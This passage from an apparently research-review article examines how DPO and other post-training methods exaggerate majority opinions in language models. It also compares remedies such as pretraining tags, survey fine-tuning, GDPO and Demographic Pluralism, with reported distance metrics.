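The formula for DPO helps explain why it can flatten opinions so severely. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and a share *r* of raters prefer A. For an ideal learner, minimizing the DPO loss gives

new odds of A = old odds of A × (*r*/(1 − *r*))^(1/β)

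where β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the earlier model. If 60% of raters prefer A and β is 0.1, a common setting, the odds are multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that started at 60/40 would end at about 99/1. With β at 0.5, it would end at 77/23. Real training may stop well before this point, but the formula shows that a perfectly representative set of raters wouldn't prevent flattening.

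In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train two small models on pairs in which the preferred answers followed the distribution of opinion in a country. During training, the models' preference for the majority's answers over the alternatives grew, while their preference for the smallest minority's answers fell.

In controlled experiments for *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu and colleagues found that models exaggerated the majority's share of the training data most after supervised fine-tuning alone or when DPO came last. The models exaggerated it least when supervised fine-tuning was followed by DPO and then GRPO, a method that samples several answers and reinforces those that score above average. When the models reasoned before answering, the proportions of their answers stayed close to those in the training data. Models that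 reason may therefore exaggerate majorities less, although this experiment measured only how often answers matched each group's majority answer.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data could remove a model's strong leaning towards one party, but DPO on balanced data left the leaning almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues had created these leanings with fine-tuning, so opinions learned in pretraining might behave differently.

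### What could happen to the benefit of tags

The MAPLE models provide the only direct check. The 3-billion-parameter base model that Mukherjee and colleagues trained with tags gained 8.4 points on GlobalOpinionQA, and its chat version gained less. For the smaller model, the chat version gained more than the base version (see the earlier table of MAPLE's opinion results).

Post-training might have erased some of what the larger model learned from its tags, or the model might still have that knowledge but not show it in its answers. Jang and colleagues' results make the second possibility plausible, because their models could describe distributions they could not reproduce. Someone could test this by asking tagged and untagged chat models to state percentages, though models as small as MAPLE may be bad at this.

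Post-training could also make a model respond less to the tags. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that stronger post-training makes models harder to steer towards a particular perspective through the prompt. A country or newspaper tag also works by changing the prompt, though it is not quite the same as a request to adopt a perspective.

Developers might be able to prevent some of the loss by also using tags in post-training. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on passages with short descriptions of features such as topic, setting and people. Unlike a MeCo model, these models learned to predict the descriptions, so they learned how common each kind of passage was.

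In post-training, the models saw a description before each example answer, but the description counted little toward the loss. The models therefore learned to write a good answer for a given description without learning to prefer the descriptions that were common in the post-training data. When used, the finished models first generated a description and then wrote an answer to fit it. The table shows how varied the 2.5-billion-parameter models' stories were, measured by entropy.

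| Model | Variety |
|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.56 |
| Ordinary post-training | 6.88 |
| Descriptions in both stages | 8.30 |
| Same model, but without generating a description first | 7.01 |

The method recovered about 85% of the lost variety, and scores on knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed. The descriptions had to be in pretraining too. When Springer and colleagues added them only in post-training, variety stayed close to the ordinary level.

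This is the best evidence that tags in pretraining can protect a distribution from post-training. But the experiments measured the variety of stories and chat responses, and a model can produce varied opinions in the wrong proportions. The method also preserves the proportions in the corpus, so to represent residents, a developer would have to sample tags using population weights instead of letting the model choose them.

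Even then, the model could flatten opinions within each tag. As in the earlier example of three countries, population weights wouldn't correct that error.

### Remedies that don't need tags

Tags in pretraining may be unnecessary if developers can correct the distribution later, for example by training the model on survey results. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built SubPOP, a dataset of 22 American groups' answers to 3,229 Pew questions. They fine-tuned four base models so that the probability of each answer, given a group and a question, matched the share of the group that chose it.

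On questions from other Pew surveys, the best model's Wasserstein distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094 on a 0-to-1 scale. A uniform guess scored 0.178, and a fresh sample of respondents would score about 0.031 because of sampling error. Suh and colleagues report an overall reduction of 32% to 46%, but their published averages for the four models imply 32% to 40%. The improvement was about as large on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs.

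The fine-tuned models also improved for groups that weren't in the training data, such as people aged 18 to 29. Before fine-tuning, naming a level of education in the prompt didn't move Llama-2-7B's answers towards those of people with that education. Afterwards it did, even for levels that the model hadn't trained on. A good provenance tag should have this effect, and fine-tuning achieved it with a few thousand survey questions rather than a new pretraining run.

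More data would help, but slowly. Training on a quarter of the dataset gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from training on all of it. Suh and colleagues project that one of the models would need 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions, to reach a distance of 0.07. They trained and tested the models on multiple-choice answers, so the results don't show that the models would express opinions in the right proportions in conversation.

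Yao and colleagues tried to correct the distribution of opinions in longer responses with group distributional preference optimization (GDPO). The model first chooses a level of agreement and then writes a response that expresses it. One part of the loss pushes the probabilities of the levels towards the survey shares. The other part applies DPO to responses for a given level, so that the preferences of people with different opinions no longer conflict in training.

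With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the average Jensen–Shannon distance for three countries was 0.07 to 0.09 with GDPO, 0.12 to 0.14 with supervised fine-tuning, and 0.33 to 0.39 with DPO. However, a judging model found the chosen opinion in only 57% to 59% of the written responses, so someone reading them might not see the calibrated distribution. GDPO also requires a separate model for each country.

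Wu and colleagues' method, Demographic Pluralism, leaves the model unchanged. It divides a population by age and gender, and by whichever of education, religion and ethnicity a language model selects as relevant to the question. It then generates several perspectives for each group, gets a distribution of answers for each perspective, and averages the distributions. It uses population statistics but no survey answers.

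The method matched survey answers more closely than Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on text from different communities. Across four models and two benchmarks, its Jensen–Shannon distance from the survey answers was 8.4% to 26.4% lower. For Qwen3-14B on GlobalOpinionQA, the distance was 0.276, compared with 0.337 for Modular Pluralism. The method was also closer to the survey on questions where more than 60% of people gave the same answer, so the improvement didn't come only from spreading answers more evenly.

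Using one perspective per group instead of several raised Qwen2.5-7B's distance for whole countries from 0.21 to 0.31 on the part of GlobalOpinionQA for which Wu and colleagues could check individual groups. Averaging several perspectives within each group seems to restore some of the disagreement that a post-trained model leaves out.

Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by population. The distance for Qwen3-14B was 0.276 with equal weights and 0.284 with population weights. Wu and colleagues found that the model's estimates tended to be worse for larger groups, so population weighting gave more influence to worse estimates. The population weights were also approximate, because they were calculated as if characteristics such as age and religion were independent.

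The three remedies were tested with different questions, distance measures and starting points, so their results can't be ranked directly. However, Wu and colleagues compared their method with a technique for fine-tuning on survey data that Yong Cao and colleagues published in 2025. The table shows Jensen–Shannon distances on questions that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Plain prompt | Fine-tuned on survey data | Demographic Pluralism |
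|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.327 | 0.217 | 0.292 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.417 | 0.362 | 0.272 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.394 | 0.539 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.406 | 0.314 | 0.281 |

Fine-tuning gave the best result of all with Mistral but did worse than a plain prompt with Qwen2.5. Demographic Pluralism was more consistent. Suh and colleagues got steadier improvements from fine-tuning, perhaps because they started with base models or because their questions covered a single country.

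Nobody seems to have compared these remedies with tagged pretraining. The most informative test would be to fine-tune the tagged and untagged MAPLE models on the same survey data, then test both on new questions with the country named in the prompt. If the untagged model did as well as the tagged one, tags would add little wherever good surveys exist. The tagged model would be most likely to keep an advantage when there were only a few survey questions to train on, as with a local issue such as car-free streets.
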